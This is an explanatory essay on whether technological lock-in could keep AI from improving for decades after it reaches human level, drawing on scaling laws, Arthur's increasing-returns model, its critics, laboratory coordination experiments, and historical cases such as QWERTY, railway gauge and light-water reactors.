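# Could technological lock-in stall AI for decades after it reaches human level?

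## What a stall by lock-in would be

Technological lock-in occurs when a technology stays dominant because switching away from it is expensive or hard to coordinate, even though a better one is within reach. The usual cause is increasing returns to adoption: a technology becomes better or cheaper as more people use it, so a later rival has to be good enough to overcome its head start. In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur showed that a market can settle on the worse of two options this way. In a stall by lock-in, artificial intelligence (AI) systems would match skilled people and then stop improving for decades, because companies, chip makers and researchers had all committed to one way of building AI and could not switch to another.

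### How today's systems work

Most leading AI systems are large language models, programs that take in text and continue it. Nearly all of them rest on the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces GPT, LLaMA, Claude and Gemini back to that one paper. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI at about human level.)

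A neural network is a long series of simple calculations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A transformer splits text into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and updates each list with information from other pieces, an operation called attention. Older "recurrent" networks read a text piece by piece, whereas a transformer can process a whole training text at once, which suits chips that do many multiplications in parallel. The drawback is that attention compares the pieces pair by pair, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times the work.

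Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly guesses the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the guesses. Developers track the average error, or loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan writes that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

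In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that in the past year the later stages of training have begun to use more compute (calculation) than pretraining. Finished models also use compute when they answer, by first writing out long chains of reasoning. But their parameters stay frozen, so they don't keep learning from their work as an employee would.

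What persuaded companies to spend so heavily was a regularity that researchers call scaling laws. As compute, data and model size grow together, the loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power law:

loss ≈ a × compute^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for handling the dangers of advanced AI, cites a study in which such trends held over six orders of magnitude. The exponent b is small. If it is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and lowering it by another 11 per cent takes ten times as much again. A plateau, meaning a period in which the best achieved performance stops rising, could therefore occur because developers run out of money for compute, long before they reach any mathematical limit.

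Better methods and better chips offset some of the expense. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips give 1.5 times more calculation per dollar, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithmic progress (improvement in methods that gives the same performance from less compute) contributes a factor of three. Together, these multiply to about eleven a year. If spending stayed flat, the other two factors would still give about 4.5 a year, so a stall seems to require more than a halt in spending growth. The 4.5 figure is probably too high, since *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that the pace of algorithmic progress appears to depend on investment too.

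The chips are part of the approach. Most of the calculation in a neural network consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers, and the industry has designed its processors around that operation. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, two Google DeepMind engineers writing on the blog Computer Architecture Today, describe the resulting loop, in which hardware favours certain methods, those methods come to dominate, and companies then build even more specialised chips for them.

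### What counts as leaving the approach

Each of these choices is part of a larger one. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lays them out as a family tree. It starts with neural networks in the 1950s, followed by modern deep learning (networks of many layers) around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022, and models that reason at length in 2024. A successor could branch off at any of these points. The alternatives in the table come from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Computer Architecture Today, and Genewein and colleagues.

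| Level | What the field has committed to | What leaving could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Learning from examples | Systems that reason from hand-written knowledge |
| Deep learning | Many-layered networks, adjusted in small steps | Networks of "spiking" artificial neurons, closer to the brain's |
| Large language models | Pretraining on human text | Learning from the start by trial and error |
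| Transformer | Attention | Mamba or S4, designs whose work grows only in proportion to the length of the text |
| Chips and software | Matrix multiplication on GPU-like processors | Analog computing, or chips that use look-up tables and addition |

The last row describes what the others are built on, and the field could be locked in at that level without being locked in at the levels above it. A laboratory could replace the transformer with Mamba and keep its chips, its data and most of its staff, but giving up matrix multiplication would strand nearly all of its investment.

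Whether lock-in can stall progress depends on what the limit is. If the limit is the amount of computation attention needs on long texts, a new architecture can fix it, and being locked into GPUs would do no harm. A different possible limit is what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human ideas cannot form new concepts from raw observation. They think it highly improbable, for example, that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science from before Newton, would derive general relativity. A different architecture, such as Mamba, would presumably fail too if trained on the same text. If the hypothesis is right, lock-in would stall progress only if the field could not move beyond training on human text, whatever architecture it used.

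People who argue about whether "the paradigm" will last often disagree about how broadly to define it. The term comes from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines the current paradigm very broadly, by the scaling of compute and data, by learning and search, and by innovations that make these more efficient. *The Transformer Paradigm* (2026) holds that the transformer brought a new principle of inference and didn't just enlarge deep learning, so replacing it would presumably count as another revolution. A switch from transformers to large Mamba models could therefore fall within the paradigm under the first definition and end it under the second. The lock-in question is about the combination the industry actually uses, which is large transformers, trained on data and then by reinforcement learning, on GPU-like chips.

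### Human level

Researchers don't agree on what counts as human level. Genewein and colleagues set it at the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of test batteries psychologists use on people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses the 99th percentile of skilled adults. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects comparison with humans, arguing that human cognition is not general either, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

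For lock-in, the useful threshold for human level is a system that does most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person, because at about that point AI could take over the search for its own successor. In December 2026, AI is ahead of most experts in some fields, notably mathematics, where Genewein and colleagues cite an AI proof of "blowup" in a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. It is still behind professionals on much freelance work. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 41.3 per cent on an index of real freelance projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

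Genewein and colleagues also report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach will not reach human level without additions such as longer memory and learning on the job. The lock-in hypothesis rests on the unstated assumption that those additions work. A stall below human level would be different because people would have to do most of the work of finding a way out.

### The four conditions

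A stall by lock-in requires all of the following:

1. The current approach stops improving at human level or somewhat above it.
2. A better approach is reachable, in the sense that researchers could find it and build it with the knowledge and money of the time.
3. The field fails to switch.
4. The failure lasts twenty years or more, although AI systems can themselves do research.

The probability of a stall by lock-in is the product of the probabilities of the four conditions, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. If each is 50 per cent, the product is about 6 per cent. The assumption matters because a field that has ignored a better approach for five years is more likely to ignore it for twenty than a field picked at random.

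If no approach within reach can pass a bound set by physics, mathematics, data or cost, the stall is a hard limit rather than lock-in. A temporary plateau is also different, because the field adopts the successor once it is ready, and progress resumes within a few years of the old approach running out. Governments or companies could also stop progress on purpose, which Genewein and colleagues list as a separate bottleneck, but people could reverse that decision.

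The abstraction barrier is one reason to think AI might stop improving near human level. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues against this by pointing to chess, where the best program has a rating of 3643 and the best human ever reached 2882. It also reports searching for a principled argument that AI must stop at human parity and finding none. But chess is an easy case, because a program can play itself millions of times and every game has a clear result, while most intellectual work has no such score. Genewein and colleagues list the difficulty of judging superhuman work among the things that might halt progress. They still think a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems, because speed, memory and the number of copies all grow with compute.

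The difference between a trap and a hard limit has a compact formal statement in Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, which concerns science in general. Give every possible framework f a cost C(f), which is higher the worse the framework predicts, the harder it is to calculate with and the more it obscures. A field improves by small steps downhill:

f(next) = f(now) − η∇C(f(now))

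Here ∇C is the local slope and η is the speed at which the community absorbs changes. Progress stops where the slope is close to zero. The field is trapped if C(f(now)) > C(f\*) as well, where f\* is the best framework of all. The slope is also zero at a hard limit, where nothing better is within reach, so the field can't tell the two situations apart from the slope alone. The formula leaves out the cost of switching frameworks. A better approach that would cost the whole industry thirty years of income is not reachable in practice.

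Most of the disagreement is about switching. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, expects plateaus to be temporary and says progress afterwards could be very fast, because cheap compute accumulates in the meantime. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts a few months of confusion while laboratories try out proposals they already have. It also applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted t₀ years has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of lasting t more. The transformer has gone nine years without an equally important successor, so the median wait is another nine years, with a 25 per cent chance of three or less. The essay treats this estimate of the wait as an upper bound, since the number of researchers keeps growing. But the same formula gives a 31 per cent chance (9/29) of a wait of more than twenty years. If no successor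 were available in all that time, the cause would be a limit rather than lock-in, because there would be no alternative to turn down.

AI could also stall because researchers stop looking for alternatives. Llion Jones, a co-inventor of the transformer, told a conference that the technology's power and flexibility had "stopped us from looking for better", VentureBeat reported. Jones recalled the years before 2017, when researchers kept tweaking recurrent networks for small gains that the transformer soon made irrelevant. But the field did then abandon recurrent networks, so the precedent is also evidence against lasting lock-in. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* names more material reasons to stay with the current approach: infrastructure that suits only that approach, a workforce with matching skills, and the risk of stranding both.

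However, much of this pull comes from the existing approach's success. Jones concedes that more people would be searching for alternatives if the technology were worse. If further investment in it stopped improving performance, the resulting plateau would therefore weaken the pull that is supposed to prolong the stall.

The best reply is probably that a stalled human-level system could still be very profitable. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year even if investment stopped growing. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Companies could spend a long time selling the same intelligence at falling prices while the best performance stayed flat.

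They would all have to be content with that, though. *Pathways to AGI* recounts that Google had a working conversational system in 2021 but held it back, and that OpenAI then released ChatGPT on the same architecture and had 100 million users in two months. Google's caution delayed its own product but not the field. But OpenAI was using a published design and chips that anyone with money could buy. A defector who needed a new kind of chip would face the circular problem that Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe, in which nobody uses alternative hardware because it lacks support, and it lacks support because nobody uses it.

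A durable ceiling would be a plateau of two decades or more, which is longer than modern deep learning has existed (sixteen years, by the essay's dating). If the field ignored a better approach for eight years and then moved to it, lock-in would have been real but far too short to count as a durable ceiling. The researchers would also no longer all be human. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have already begun to automate more of the work of building themselves. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes an independent analysis that found the company develops its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an AI evaluation group, had found most informative,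 as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

Faster research does not determine the direction of research. Mabrok argues that AI inherits the content of human knowledge without the habits that keep people working in established ways, because it has no career to protect and no doctorate in the old method, and the abandoned alternatives are all in its training data. Yet Mabrok also observes that the great majority of AI work in science today speeds up research inside existing frameworks, which makes them harder to leave. A human-level AI research workforce could worsen lock-in if its owners used it only to refine the transformer.

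## Theory and laboratory tests of lock-in

The economic theory of lock-in starts from Arthur's model, and much of the later dispute is about what happens in that model when people can look ahead.

### Arthur's model

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, each when their old machine wears out. They choose whichever technology gives them the higher return at that moment and keep it permanently. Half the buyers (type R) naturally prefer A, and the other half (type S) prefer B. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price or promote it.

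Both technologi­es pay more as more people adopt them. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adoptions, an R-buyer gets

a_R + r × n_A from A, or b_R + r × n_B from B

where a_R is larger than b_R. An S-buyer's payoffs have the same form, with constants a_S, b_S and s, but here b_S is the larger.

The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a numerical example of lock-in, adapted from Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Each buyer gets 10 units of value from its favourite technology and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier adoption of the one it picks. At first R-buyers take A and S-buyers take B. But once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, its lead is worth more than 2 units, which outweighs an S-buyer's preference for B. From then on every buyer takes A, and each sale widens its lead.

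Which technology gets there first depends on the order in which buyers arrive. Arthur treats the order as random because it depends on small events that no observer could know about. A's lead over B is therefore a random walk. It goes up or down by one with each sale, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin, until it passes 20 in either direction. Probability theorists call such limits absorbing barriers because the walk cannot come back from them. Such a walk takes N² steps on average to get N away from its start, so the market takes about 441 sales (21²) on average to lock in permanently.

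The barriers depend on how strong the preferences are. If S-buyers preferred B by only 1 unit instead of 2, A would need a lead of about 10 while B still needed about 20, and A would win roughly two times in three. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could calculate those odds but couldn't predict which technology would win.

Under diminishing returns, a technology benefits each new adopter less as more people use it. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, because the good dam sites are used first. A large lead then shrinks, so the market splits about evenly and early accidents have no lasting effect. Under increasing returns, early accidents decide which technology wins. The winner may be the worse technology, and a small tax or subsidy can't undo the result.

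Arthur allows an exception to lock-in. Both technologies can survive if further adoption stops raising their payoffs. A plateau in AI performance would not necessarily meet this condition, because wider use could keep making the systems cheaper after they stopped improving.

### A better technology that nobody starts

With two types of buyer, neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur's other example has one type of buyer, and technology B starts out worse than A but improves faster as more people adopt it. A buyer's payoff is 10 + 0.1n from A and 4 + 0.3n from B, where n is the number of earlier adoptions of the chosen technology.

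| Earlier adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| B pays | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

When A and B have the same number of users, B is better once that number exceeds 30. But the first buyer would get 10 units from A and 4 from B, and so takes A. The next buyer would get 10.1 from A and still only 4 from B, and after 100 sales of A the gap is 20 to 4. A therefore wins every time, and chance plays no part. If a hundred buyers all take A, they get 1,495 units in total, whereas they would have got 1,885 if they had all taken B. In a small market A is the better choice, because B's early buyers get less than they would have from A, and B's total moves ahead only after the 61st buyer.

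Somebody would have to pay those early buyers. If A has no users yet, B's first buyer needs 6 units to be as well off as with A, the next needs 5.7, and after 20 buyers B can compete unaided. The whole subsidy comes to 63 units. If A already has 100 users, B's first buyer needs 16, the payments continue through 54 buyers, and the total is about 435. As a rule of thumb,

subsidy ≈ (payoff gap)² ÷ (2 × B's gain per adoption)

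Delay is expensive because the subsidy grows with the square of the gap. When the gap goes from 6 to 16, less than a threefold increase, the subsidy goes up about sevenfold. A subsidy that is slightly too small achieves nothing, since an offer of 5 units to every buyer still leaves the first one better off with A. Arthur therefore advises a government with a clear favourite to tilt the market towards it at the outset.

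An owner of B could recover the money by charging later buyers for B's advantage. Ignoring interest, the owner would break even with the 41st customer if A started with no users, and with the 108th if A started with 100. With these numbers, an owner who knew the payoffs and had money to spend could break the lock-in at a profit.

### Why users stay

Arthur's buyers never switch, so the model has nothing in it about the cost of switching. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, an article about the standard typewriter keyboard, supplied that part. Puffert summarises David's three conditions for lock-in, and railways illustrate all of them:

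- The parts of the system are interrelated. Wheels have to fit the track, and track has to fit the wheels.
- Returns increase with use. A line is worth more if the neighbouring lines have the same gauge (the width between the rails).
- Investment is hard to reverse. Equipment and skills acquired for one technique are worth little with another.

Durable equipment alone would delay a switch only until it wore out. But when parts have to fit together and wear out at different times, each replacement has to match whatever is still in service. Puffert notes that none of the original railway equipment built for a specific gauge in the early nineteenth century is still running, yet the gauge has outlasted it. So for a stall of twenty years or more, how long any one machine lasts probably matters less than how tightly the parts depend on each other.

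### Foresight and sponsors

The most influential critics of this theory are the economists Liebowitz and Margolis. Their *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) divides path dependence, the general term for outcomes that depend on earlier choices, into three degrees. First-degree path dependence does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left once and keeps doing so for life. In the second degree, people make the best choice they can with what they know, but later learn that another would have been better. In the third degree, people know of a better alternative that is worth the cost of reaching, but still fail to take it.

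Only this last kind conflicts with standard economics, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is very rare. Their argument depends on how much of the information in the table above buyers know, and on whether early buyers benefit when later buyers make the same choice.

Suppose first that everyone's payoff depends on the final number of users, as it does with a telephone network. If buyers know the table and expect there to be more than 30 of them, they can all see that B is better. Everyone choosing B is then a stable outcome, because nobody gains by leaving. But everyone choosing A is also stable, since a buyer who tries B alone gets 4, so foresight makes the better outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. Arthur argued in a 1989 article that rational expectations about other people's choices can even make lock-in more likely.

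If payoffs are instead fixed at the moment of purchase, nobody who knows the payoff table wants to be the first to adopt either technology. Liebowitz and Margolis compare this to firms choosing between two towns. A landowner can offer the first arrivals cheap leases and recover the cost from later ones, who pay more to be near the others. The owner of the better site can afford larger inducements because that site will eventually create more wealth. The same reasoning applies to technologies that have owners, and a well-funded AI laboratory could in principle subsidize early adopters in this way.

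A technology's owner may not be able to keep all the gains from it. Arthur had considered patents and found them awkward, because competitors easily get round a narrow patent, while a broad one stops other people from exploring the technology. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that free riders may be a problem, but reply that B's owner can still win while capturing a smaller share of the gains than A's owner, because the gains from B are larger.

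They also treat the cost of organising a switch like any other cost, so if it exceeds the benefit, not switching is efficient and there is no market failure to explain. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether a government should intervene, but it is less useful for deciding whether AI could stall, because performance would be just as flat if everyone had good reasons for not switching.

Puffert's main reply is that the cases cited by supporters of the theory typically involve people who couldn't have foreseen how things would develop. Arthur also built the model for technologies without owners. In the example, buyers and suppliers might all settle on A because they wrongly expect it to stay ahead.

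David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, objects to the classification itself. He argues that if a change would leave everyone better off after all the costs of arranging it, rational people would already have made it. Third-degree path dependence is therefore close to impossible by definition, so the scarcity of examples is unsurprising. David uses "lock-in" to mean a stable state that a system can't leave without a shock from outside, such as an invention or a change in regulation. On this account, the obstacle is usually the cost of coordination. People would be happier doing something else if everybody else did it too, but nobody can get them all to switch.

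David also explains why pioneers so often choose without regard to the larger system. The IBM engineers who hurried out an early personal computer did not consider how much memory later users would need to run several large programs at once. They acted sensibly for their own purposes, and others built on the result. People then cope with the consequences through patches and workarounds, which David regards as real improvements, though tightly constrained by the earlier choice. If AI became locked in, progress would therefore probably be slow and expensive, at least for a while, and outsiders might find it hard to distinguish from ordinary progress.

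The critics are more convincing than their opponents when someone knows which technology is better and can own it, but their remedy is much less effective when nobody yet knows which is better.

### Experiments with known payoffs

If both outcomes are stable, theory alone doesn't settle which one people will reach. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, tested this question in the laboratory with 80 participants. Each market had four participants, two of each of two types, much like buyers and sellers. A platform was worth more to participants when more of the other type were on it, and less when the other participant of their own type was on it too. Each contest between two platforms lasted 15 periods. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was available for the first five periods, and after that participants chose freely in every period.

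In one version, each participant earned 9 points a period after fees if all four gathered on the better platform, and 7 if they all gathered on the worse one (payoffs reprinted in Heggedal and Helland, 2014, *Platform Selection in the Lab*). Moving first was risky because anyone who left the group had nobody to trade with and earned 1.

Hossain and Morgan ran sixty of these contests, and no group got stuck on the worse platform. When the better platform arrived late and charged more, it still had 90 per cent of the market after four periods, according to a summary by Hossain's university, HKUST (2010). When the better platform had the head start, a worse newcomer drew some people away for two periods and then lost them. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* argued from these results that the theory should be dropped, except perhaps for languages, where switching is truly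 difficult.

A follow-up by Hossain, Dylan Minor and John Morgan used markets of four or eight people. Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* (2012) reports that nearly all converged on one platform, even when the two were identical. Both platforms survived only when the types' separate preferences substantially outweighed the difference in quality. This is mildly encouraging for a new technology because it suggests that customers with unusual needs can keep it on the market while it is not yet good enough for everyone else.

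Heggedal and Helland then showed, in an experiment with 108 students at BI Norwegian Business School, that the good result can disappear when a single number in each payoff table is changed. In the sessions with the original payoffs, they reproduced the original result, and the better platform's share stayed above 80 per cent from about the fourth period of free choice. In the other sessions, they changed the reward for being the only member of one's type on the worse platform while both members of the other type were there. In the version described above, this reward went from 8 points after fees to 19.

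By standard theory the change should make no difference. The situation can't last, because the missing participant is alone on the other platform earning 1 and would do better to come over. The same outcomes are stable as before, and a participant's best reply to any given choices by the others is unchanged. Yet when the worse platform had the head start, groups failed to coordinate on the better one. More than half of the participants chose it at first, but in the last of the three contests in each session its share stayed below 30 per cent throughout the ten periods of free choice. These are the averages in that version for the last contest, calculated from Heggedal and Helland's results for each market:

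| Share choosing the better platform | Worse platform had the head start | Better platform had the head start |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 93% | 99% |
| One reward increased | 24% | 51% |

Heggedal and Helland attribute the collapse to a simple kind of learning, in which people repeat whatever has paid them well. They interpret the larger reward as a high monopoly profit. In a real market, this might go to a supplier that stays with the old technology after its competitors have left and has all the customers to itself. The prospect of that profit can keep drawing people back even though the profit never lasts.

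But these markets did not lock in to the worse platform. With the increased reward, 27 per cent of participants changed platform from one period to the next, compared with 4 per cent under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland say this is not a "QWERTY" outcome, because behaviour never settles. The experiment is better evidence that people can fail to coordinate on a good technology than that they get trapped on a bad one.

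The head start is more relevant to lock-in. Across all sessions, starting with the worse platform lowered the chance of choosing the better one by 9 percentage points under the original payoffs and 11 under the altered ones. In the table, the head start hardly matters when coordination is easy, but it seems to matter a lot when coordination is already failing. Each cell covers only four or five markets, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

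Hossain and Morgan's finding is also unusual among experiments of this kind. Heggedal and Helland point out that groups often fail to coordinate in other laboratory games where one stable outcome is better for everyone. An example is the stag hunt, in which hunters do best by cooperating but each can play it safe by hunting alone.

Another possible gap is status quo bias, people's tendency to prefer what they already have. *The Qwerty Phenomenon* argues that earlier studies rejected lock-in because they left this bias out, and that whoever reaches customers first sets a status quo that those customers can hardly escape. It still predicts that the harm will be temporary, because innovators eventually displace the old leader with new business models.

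Heggedal and Helland's data show some sign of habit. Under the altered payoffs, participants who had chosen the better platform in one period were more likely to choose it in the next, even after allowing for what they had earned from it. But five periods with a platform is little time for a status quo to form. The games also include the increasing returns David described but almost none of the irreversible investment, since no participant had spent years learning to use a platform or had to scrap a factory to leave it.

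### When nobody knows the payoffs

The participants in these games could all look up what each platform would pay, but an AI laboratory considering a successor to the transformer has no table of payoffs. It may see that a new design performs worse today, like B at 4 against 10, without knowing whether the design will improve quickly with investment or not at all.

Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a 1991 model by the economist Robin Cowan in which each trial of a technology improves it and reduces the uncertainty about how good it is. Users may therefore settle on the technology they have tried most, even if another would have turned out better with the same attention. A planner who counted the value of the information to everyone would experiment more than individual users do. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this is, at least in principle, third-degree path dependence.

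Arthur's numbers give an idea of the cost of not knowing which technology will improve. Suppose ten candidates all pay 4 at first, only one of them improves as B does, and it takes ten adoptions to test each one. With A at 10, each failure costs the sponsor 60 units. A sponsor that tries the candidates in random order will go through 4.5 failures on average, which raises the expected cost from 63 units to 333. It would still break even at about the 68th customer, so the investment could still be worthwhile. But a smaller sponsor that could afford only one attempt would have a 90 per cent chance of losing its money, and competitors might copy the winner once someone else had paid to identify it.

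Ignorance also makes lock-in hard to prove. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss the claim that electric cars might now be better than petrol cars if they had received a century of development. Nobody can test this, because nobody knows what that development would have produced. Any claim that AI researchers have passed over a better approach has the same problem. A new design that performs worse than the transformer today might be a worse idea, or might just have had less work put into it.

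In one respect, switching was harder in the games than it is in research. Participants had to choose one platform, whereas a laboratory can test a new design on a small scale while continuing to use the old one. The value of such tests depends on whether small trials predict the results of large ones. If a design shows its advantages only after heavy investment, small trials will keep producing misleading results.

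In such cases, David advises keeping options open for longer than impatient markets would, and spending on information before making commitments that are hard to reverse. Waiting also has costs, and Arthur points out that trying large numbers of unknown technologies is expensive, as is being locked in to an inferior one.

### What to measure

In a real case, the decision to switch comes down to a comparison. A switch is worth making if

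discounted future gains > subsidy to early users + abandoned equipment and skills + cost of coordination + cost of failed trials

If the gains are larger and the field still doesn't move, it is locked in even by Liebowitz and Margolis's strict standard. If only the cost of coordination tips the balance, they would call staying put efficient and David would call it lock-in. To make the comparison, and to judge how long a lock-in might last, one would need to know:

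- How far the rival falls short for a user choosing today, since the subsidy grows with roughly the square of that gap.
- How quickly each technology improves with use and investment, and whether the established one has levelled off.
- How much of the established technology's advantage the rival can take over. If half of the 10 units that A gained from its first 100 users carried over to B, for instance because B could run the same software, the subsidy would fall from about 435 to about 207.
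- How often users have to buy again, and whether they can replace one part of the system without the rest.
- What users expect others to do, because a technology that everyone expects to fail may fail for that reason alone.
- How many untested candidates there are, what a reliable test of one costs, and how large the trial has to be.
- Whether anyone has both the money to pay for all this and a way to keep enough of the gains.

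## Technologies that stayed dominant while rivals waited

Past technologies give some idea of how long lock-in lasts and what ends it. The relevant facts in each case are which limit people knew about, whether a better rival existed, how long the established technology stayed dominant, what kept it there, and what displaced it. For a stall in AI, it also matters whether performance stopped improving while that technology was dominant.

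### Keyboards and railways

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example of lock-in and probably one of the weakest. Christopher Latham Sholes designed it for his typewriter of the 1870s, in which each key swung a metal bar up to the paper. Neighbouring bars jammed if the typist struck their keys in quick succession. Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that Sholes solved this by putting two letters side by side in the machine only if they rarely occur together in English. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, letters with neighbouring bars occur together 146 times with QWERTY, compared with the 2,358 times they would have if the same machine had used the rival Dvorak layout.

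August Dvorak and a colleague patented the Dvorak keyboard, a rival to QWERTY, in 1936, and David's account of lock-in relied on experiments in which it was far faster. The most dramatic result came from a US Navy study of 1944, in which typists retrained on Dvorak improved eleven times as fast as those who practised on QWERTY. Galbraith and Kay report that Dvorak himself, then a lieutenant commander, ran the study and wrote it up. A government test of 20 typists in 1956 found no case for switching. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) showed that the early experiments were dubious and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse. As Puffert recounts, they cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts QWERTY's disadvantage higher, at about 10 per cent.

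Even that is small compared with the time it takes to relearn. If retraining took 100 hours, a typist would need about 2,100 hours of typing to make up that time if she became 5 per cent faster, or 1,100 if she became 10 per cent faster.

Galbraith and Kay deny that QWERTY is a case of path dependence at all. They point out that free software now lets anyone rearrange a computer keyboard, yet hardly anyone does. But the software removes only the cost of new equipment. Typists still have to learn the new layout, and they still have to use QWERTY on everyone else's machine. Galbraith and Kay also say that Sholes's anti-jamming arrangement mattered less once a different kind of typewriter took over around 1900. But a layout that has outlived its original purpose by more than a century is a fair example of path dependence, even if the harm is slight.

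Railway gauge has lasted even longer. George Stephenson took the width of 4 feet 8½ inches from a tramway for horse-drawn coal carts and used it on the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. More than half the world's track now has that gauge. In the late 1830s locomotive builders complained that it left too little room for powerful engines. Many engineers today would still choose a wider gauge, but according to Puffert they don't think the gain would justify the cost of conversion. This nearly complete lock-in didn't stop performance from rising. Soon after the early complaints, designers found ways to build better locomotives within the same width, and trains now run on that gauge at 300 kilometres an hour.

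Railways that changed gauge did so to match their neighbours rather than to get a better width. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s and settled on one fairly quickly once long-distance traffic grew. Spain has kept its own gauge because converting would cost an estimated $5 billion.

British coal wagons are a less famous but more worrying case. The economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking their small size in 1915. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent and given society a return of about 24 per cent on the investment. Scott found that few customers benefited from the small wagons, though another historian, Van Vleck, defended them as convenient for small deliveries. Collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, while the railways ran the trains. A railway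 would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and the law obliged it either to carry them or to compensate their owners. The wagons survived until the state nationalised both industries after the Second World War, when the problem was quickly remedied. Better wagons, which anyone could have built, were therefore delayed for at least thirty years because no single owner could collect the gains.

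### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is closer to AI in expense and technical difficulty. A reactor splits uranium atoms, which release neutrons that split more atoms. Most designs need a moderator to slow the neutrons and a coolant to carry away the heat that makes electricity. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Canada developed reactors that use heavy water, in which the hydrogen is a heavier isotope. These can run on natural uranium, whereas light-water reactors need enriched fuel. Britain and France began with graphite as the moderator and gas as the coolant.

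John Lindberg writes in Nuclear Engineering International that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. Gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors were good at making plutonium for weapons, which governments wanted at first. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the later dominance of light water largely to the US Navy. The navy wanted a submarine that could stay submerged without air for a diesel engine, and Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme, backed pressurised water. The navy also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, in the submarine Seawolf. Lindberg says it was better in theory but less reliable.

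By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more. Two of the navy's contractors, Westinghouse and General Electric, were by then also building civilian power stations. The Atomic Energy Commission had wanted more research before the first big American station, at Shippingport, was built, but the government went ahead with a light-water reactor.

The two companies then paid for early adoption, as Liebowitz and Margolis say the owner of a good technology will do. They offered stations at a fixed price and bore any extra costs. For Oyster Creek, announced in 1963, General Electric promised electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60 per cent below the figure the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted the year before. American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. In Europe, US subsidies covered only reactor types that Americans had already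 tested. Cowan describes how European orders then reassured American utilities, whose own orders reassured the Europeans.

None of these buyers had much evidence. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had run for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was designed to produce 926. If Cowan is right that light water was the worse technology, the case also weakens the argument that sponsors protect markets from bad choices. Sponsors back whatever technology they own, and the navy had given these two sponsors a head start with light water.

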